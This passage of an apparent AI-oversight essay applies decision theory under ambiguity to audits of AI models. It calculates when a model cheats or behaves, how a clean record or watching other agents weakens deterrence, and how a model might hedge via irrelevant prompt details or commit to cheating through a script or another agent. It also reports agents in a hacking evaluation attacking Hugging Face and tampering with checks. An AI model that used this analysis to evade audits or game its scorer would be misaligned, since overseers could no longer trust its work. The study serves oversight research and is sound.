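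The proof turns the contract into a zero-sum game. Suppose an ambiguous contract leads the agent to choose an action M, which may itself be a mixture, and gives the agent utility U. Let T be the set of all payment rules that cost the principal the same expected amount as before when the agent chooses M. An imaginary opponent picks a rule from T to make the agent's utility as low as possible. If the agent can choose any mixture of actions, the minimax theorem says that the order of the choices doesn't matter:

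max over actions of (min over rules in T) = min over rules in T of (max over actions).

The left side equals U. M guarantees the agent U because every rule in T pays the same on average for M. No other action guarantees more, because T includes the original rules and M was already the best choice against those. The right side must therefore also equal U, so T contains a single rule under which M gives the agent exactly U and no action gives more. The principal can announce that rule, and the agent will choose M for the same expected payment.

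### When the model evaluates the coin

In this proof, the model averages over the coin toss first and then takes the worst case. In the two-task example, this makes the toss worth 0.1 to the model. If the model instead takes the worst case separately for heads and for tails and then averages, the toss is worth −0.1, so the model behaves.

The dispute goes back to Raiffa, who in 1961 proposed the coin toss described earlier as an answer to Ellsberg's urns. One reply is that the ambiguity returns after the toss. A model whose coin has picked task 1 faces a chance of an audit that may be as high as 0.6, and if it reconsiders then, it won't cheat. Dütting and colleagues mention a condition proposed by Bade, dynamic semi-consistency, under which players don't revise their beliefs after a coin toss unrelated to the facts. This condition rules out the hedging that the theorem needs.

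A trained policy is probably closer to a player that averages first. Training rewards its average result, and it can use any irrelevant detail of a prompt, such as whether a file name has an odd number of letters, as the coin. An overseer should therefore assume that a model can hedge unless there is evidence that it can't.

### Which benefits survive the coin

The coin works in the two-task example because one player chooses between two actions with opposite worst cases. Two separate models with one task each can't hedge this way, because each can only mix between cheating and behaving on its own task. If the first model cheats with probability m, its payoff changes by m(1.1 − 2a). The worst case is a = 0.6 for every m, which makes the change −0.1m, so cheating doesn't pay. The second model is in the same position, so one audit still deters both unless they share their rewards.

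Mixing doesn't help against a secret audit rate either, because a higher rate is worse for every strategy that includes some cheating. Secrecy can lower the number of audits, which may seem to conflict with another result of Dütting and colleagues. They prove that ambiguity can't help a principal, even against an agent that never randomises, if one of any two rules always pays at least as much as the other. Audit rates are ordered in the same way.

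An agent with an ambiguous contract fears the rule that pays it least, which the principal would be glad to apply. By contrast, a model with a secret auditor fears the highest audit rate, which is the most expensive for the auditor, so the auditor saves money by checking less often than the model fears. Randomisation doesn't threaten that saving, but the auditor could lose it if the model learns the actual audit rate from experience.

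Overseers can also hedge by randomising. Dütting and colleagues cite a 2023 result by Kambhampati that a principal who is unsure what an agent is able to do can typically gain by offering a random contract.

### How quickly a clean record removes the doubt

Suppose the model sees after every task whether an audit took place. The imprecise Dirichlet model, which the statistician Peter Walley proposed, turns such a record into a range of plausible rates. After k audits in n tasks, the range runs from

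k / (n + 2) to (k + 2) / (n + 2).

The 2 stands for two imaginary extra tasks, and the range allows for zero, one or two audits on them. Before the first task, the range runs from 0 to 1.

In the running example, the deterrence threshold is 0.25. After six tasks without an audit, the highest plausible rate is 2/8 = 0.25, and a maxmin model is indifferent between cheating and behaving. After a seventh, it is 2/9, or about 0.22, and the model cheats. Occasional audits postpone this moment. If they come at regular intervals, deterrence lasts for 1.5 / (0.25 − a) tasks, where a is the true audit rate:

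| True audit rate | Last task after which the model is still willing to behave |
|---|---|
| 0 | 6 |
| 10% | 10 |
| 20% | 30 |
| 24% | 150 |

The model stays deterred as long as k is at least 0.25n − 1.5. An overseer with a known rate would need 0.25n audits, so ambiguity saves 1.5 audits in total, however many tasks there are. A more cautious model might replace the 2 in the rule with 20, but the overseer would still save only 15 audits. A secret rate can reduce the number of audits needed by a third only if the model doesn't keep count of them.

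In some situations it wouldn't. If the model thinks the overseer may have changed its procedure, it can learn little from old records. A model that considers only the last five tasks never puts the highest plausible rate below 2/7 (about 0.29), so it behaves well indefinitely. A deployed model that starts each conversation with no memory of earlier ones may be in this position.

### What a model that never cheats can't learn

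The calculation also assumes that the model can see audits of honest work. If it observes only its own reward, the record stays empty and the model can remain honest indefinitely, as in the self-confirming equilibrium described earlier.

*Self-Confirming Equilibrium and Model Uncertainty* (Battigalli, Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues, 2015) proves that as players become more averse to ambiguity, every existing self-confirming equilibrium remains one and new ones can appear. The result applies to large populations whose members meet at random, observe their own payoffs and care only about the current round. After many rounds, a player knows the average payoff of its usual strategy but may know very little about strategies it has never tried. The more averse it is to ambiguity, the less attractive these untried strategies look, so it has less reason to switch.

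In their example, a player can take a fixed payoff, say 1.2, or play one of two versions of matching pennies. The low-stakes version pays 2 for a win and 1 for a loss, and the high-stakes version pays 4 for a win and 0 for a loss. A player with a single belief always ends up in the high-stakes version, because under any belief either heads or tails is worth at least 2 there. A moderately averse player may stay in the low-stakes version, where it has learned from long experience to expect 1.5. An extremely averse player may take the 1.2 forever, because it never learns about either game and so compares 1.2 with their worst cases of 1 and 0.

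This example assumes that players can't hedge by randomising. In the high-stakes version, tossing a coin guarantees an average payoff of 2, so a player that values the toss at that average would not get stuck. The audit game's result depends less on this assumption, because no mixture protects a cheating model against a high audit rate.

Aversion isn't necessary for a model to stay honest in this way. An ordinary model that put the audit rate at 30% would never cheat, so it would never find out that the rate was actually 0. With aversion, a much lower estimate is enough to keep the model honest. In the earlier example with the lax and strict auditors, the ordinary model cheats and so starts to learn which one it has, but the maxmin model doesn't learn this because it never cheats.

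A model that cares about later tasks has a reason to experiment. If it cheats once, it loses 1.5 if the auditor checks, but if nobody is checking, it can then gain 0.5 on every later task. The gains from four undetected violations would outweigh the loss from one failed experiment. Earlier research found that more ambiguity-averse players tend to stop experimenting after a few rounds, according to *Certainty Crises, Ambiguity Aversion and Self-Confirming Equilibrium* (Pozzi, 2025). Pozzi finds that players who perceive more ambiguity are also more likely to stick to past behaviour, even if they are only mildly averse to it.

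### Training compared with deployment

A model trained by reinforcement learning over many episodes fits the first case, in which experience removes the doubt. Training tries many responses and strengthens those that earn more reward, so the model doesn't have to decide to experiment. Suppose it cheats in 1% of 100,000 episodes and no audit catches it. By the Dirichlet rule, the highest plausible detection rate after those 1,000 violations is about 0.2%. Training would push the model towards cheating long before the 1,000th violation.

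The self-confirming case fits behaviour that training almost never produces. If a model has a one-in-a-million chance of trying a certain kind of violation in each episode, there is only about a 10% chance that it tries it at all in 100,000 episodes. Its caution could therefore survive training even if audits would never have caught the violation. The same case fits a deployed model with fixed weights that meets an unfamiliar overseer. But the overseer can't assume that the caution will last, because a single later round of training could remove it if the model happens to try the violation.

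### Learning from other models

A model that always behaves can also learn by watching others. *Mean Field Games as a Tool for AI Safety* (Graber, 2026) analyses a July 2026 incident in an OpenAI evaluation of hacking ability. About 1,200 AI agents found an improvised message board, and 684 of them attacked the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that had no part in the test. Graber uses a mean-field game, in which members of a large population respond to the overall state of the group instead of to particular opponents.

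The agents on the board had found a way to produce correct answers without doing the tasks. Many believed that the scorer would check how they had obtained the answers, although the scorer actually in use did not. In the model, attacking is a way to make a dishonest answer pass that check. Leaving out the influence of other agents, attacking is worthwhile if

πψ > (1 − π)η,

where π is the probability the agent gives to the check, ψ is the rate at which an attacker can fix its own record, and η is the rate at which it expects the defenders to catch it and shut it down. Here the fear of an audit encourages misconduct, because the agents think they can tamper with the evidence. What deters them is the fear that someone will notice the tampering. With π = 0.4 and ψ = 1, deterrence requires η to be at least 2/3.

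Defenders can raise η by planting decoy credentials that alert them when used. Even the possibility of a decoy may make an agent more careful. But agents that watched others attack for days without consequences would lower their estimate of η, so Graber warns that this kind of deterrence "erodes unless detection is sometimes real and visible". In the incident, OpenAI's monitoring did not raise an alert until a week after activity on the board had died down. Graber's warning concerns something the model leaves out, since its agents treat η as known and never revise it.

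Under the Dirichlet rule, the erosion could be fast. An agent that sees six attacks by others go undetected puts the highest plausible chance of detection at 25%, and after 100 such attacks it puts it at about 2%. Because agents can learn this by watching others, ambiguity alone is unlikely to deter models that share a message board, a memory or a set of logs. An overseer that uses decoys should let other agents see some of the detections.

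### When news reverses a plan

News can also change a player's mind about a plan it has already made. Players usually update a set of priors prior by prior, applying Bayes' rule to each one separately and then taking the worst case over the results. A different prior may give the worst case after the news than before it, which can reverse the player's choice.

Pahlke (2018), in *Dynamic Consistency in Incomplete Information Games with Multiple Priors*, gives an example from Aryal and Stauber (2014). There are three possible states. The player is nearly sure that the state is R but thinks that a probability of up to 0.05 could fall on L or O instead. Its payoffs are:

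| Action | State L | State R | State O |
|---|---|---|---|
| M | 0 | 101 | −1 |
| N | 101 | 100 | −1 |

At first, the worst prior for either action gives O a probability of 0.05. The actions pay the same in O, and M pays more in R, so the player plans to choose M. It then learns that the state isn't O, so the doubtful 0.05 can now fall on L, where M pays nothing. In the worst case, M is worth 0.95 × 101 = 95.95 and N is worth 100, so the player prefers N. If it can randomise, it drops its plan to choose M for certain and chooses M with a probability of only 1/102. It does this whenever the doubtful probability is above 1/102.

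The same thing can happen in an audit. Suppose there is a known 70% chance that nobody examines a model's work. The other 30% is split in unknown proportions between an audit and an outage that destroys the work and gives the model −0.5 whether it cheated or behaved. With the running payoffs, the expected payoff from cheating is 0.7 × 1.5 − 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.9 however the 30% is split, because a cheating model also gets −0.5 from an audit. The expected payoff from behaving is 0.7 − 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.55 in the worst case, where the whole 30% is an outage. The maxmin model therefore plans to cheat. If it then learns that there was no outage, the chance of an audit is between 0 and 0.3. Cheating now gives 0.9 in the worst case and behaving gives 1, so the model behaves.

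In the audit game, such reversals can only go from cheating to behaving. After the news, behaving has a guaranteed payoff of 1, so a maxmin model prefers to cheat only if cheating has an expected payoff above 1 under every updated prior. In that case, planning to cheat after this news would also have had a higher expected payoff than planning to behave under every original prior, so the model would have planned to cheat from the start. In the coin toss example, a model that reconsiders after the toss abandons its plan to cheat, so it can hedge only if it sticks to its plan.

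### What the analyst has to give up

A player is dynamically consistent if it never wants to depart from its best plan after receiving news. With maxmin preferences and prior-by-prior updating, this requires its set of priors to be rectangular. Aryal and Stauber explain that a set is rectangular if it can be rebuilt by combining all its probabilities for the news with all its probabilities after the news.

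The set of priors in the outage example isn't rectangular. The chance of an outage can be as high as 0.3, and so can the chance of an audit given no outage, but no prior in the set has both. A rectangular set would include that combination. Cheating would then be worth 0.7 × 0.9 − 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.48 in the worst case and behaving would still be worth 0.55, so the model would plan to behave and keep to its plan. However, the rectangular set would discard some of the information available to the model, because the added prior puts the chance that nobody examines the work at 0.7 × 0.7 = 49% when that chance is known to be 70%.

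Games make this harder because different players learn different things. Ellis (2018), in *On Dynamic Consistency in Ambiguous Games*, considers players who each know their own type but not the others', and examines three properties:

- Dynamic consistency, as above.
- Consequentialism: after the news, a player ignores whatever can no longer happen, and the way it updates doesn't depend on the other players' strategies.
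- Common ex ante behaviour: before learning their types, all players have the same beliefs and the same attitude to ambiguity, though they may value outcomes differently.

Ellis proves that if all three properties hold, and every combination of types is possible, the players act as if they had exact probabilities for one another's types. For maxmin players, this is because their common set of priors has to be rectangular for every player's information at once, which is possible only if the set has a single distribution over types. Any two of the properties can hold without this result, so an analyst who wants ambiguity about types has to give up one of the three.

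Hanany, Klibanoff and Mukerji (2019) use a generalised form of Bayesian updating to keep plans optimal at every stage. Ellis explains that this updating rule gives up consequentialism, because the updated beliefs depend on the strategies, including the player's own plan. The infra-Bayesian agents described earlier do something similar when they keep track of what they would have earned in histories they have ruled out.

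Pahlke instead lets each player build its own rectangular set. The players start from the same imprecise information but expect to learn different things, so their sets differ. She argues that Ellis's criticism doesn't apply to such players, and her approach doesn't contradict his theorem because it gives up common ex ante behaviour. She proves that sequential equilibria, in which every player's strategy is optimal at every stage, exist under these conditions, and that ambiguity can create new ones.

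The choice between these approaches changes the prediction in the outage example:

| Approach | Property it gives up | What the model plans | What it does after learning there was no outage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior-by-prior updating of the original set | Dynamic consistency | Cheat | Behave |
| Updating that protects the plan | Consequentialism | Cheat | Cheat |
| A rectangular set for each player | Common ex ante behaviour | Behave | Behave |

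Common ex ante behaviour seems the easiest assumption to give up in AI oversight, since there is little reason to expect a human overseer and a trained model to start with the same beliefs, let alone the same attitude to ambiguity. People more often give up dynamic consistency than consequentialism. Ellis cites an experiment by Dominiak and colleagues in which more participants respected consequentialism than kept to their plans. Researchers could test this directly in a language model by asking it for a plan in the outage example, telling it that there was no outage, and letting it choose again.

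Inconsistent plans also limit the earlier result that more aversion means more self-confirming equilibria. *Ambiguity attitudes and self-confirming equilibrium in sequential games* (Battigalli, Catonini and colleagues, 2019) shows that this result can fail when a player moves more than once. A player that foresees its own change of mind accounts for it in its earlier moves, which can make departing from its usual behaviour more attractive. The result still holds if no player moves more than once in a game, or if nobody randomises and the game involves no chance. An agent makes many moves in a long task, so an overseer can't assume that a more averse agent would be at least as likely to keep its honest habits.

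A player that expects to change its mind also has a reason to commit to its plan in advance. In the outage example, the model values carrying out its plan to cheat at 0.9, but values the outcome in which it behaves after the news at only 0.55. It would therefore give up as much as 0.35 to bind itself to the plan. An AI agent might do this by writing a script that cheats automatically, or by handing the job to another agent. An overseer that relies on the model changing its mind therefore has to check for such arrangements before the news arrives.
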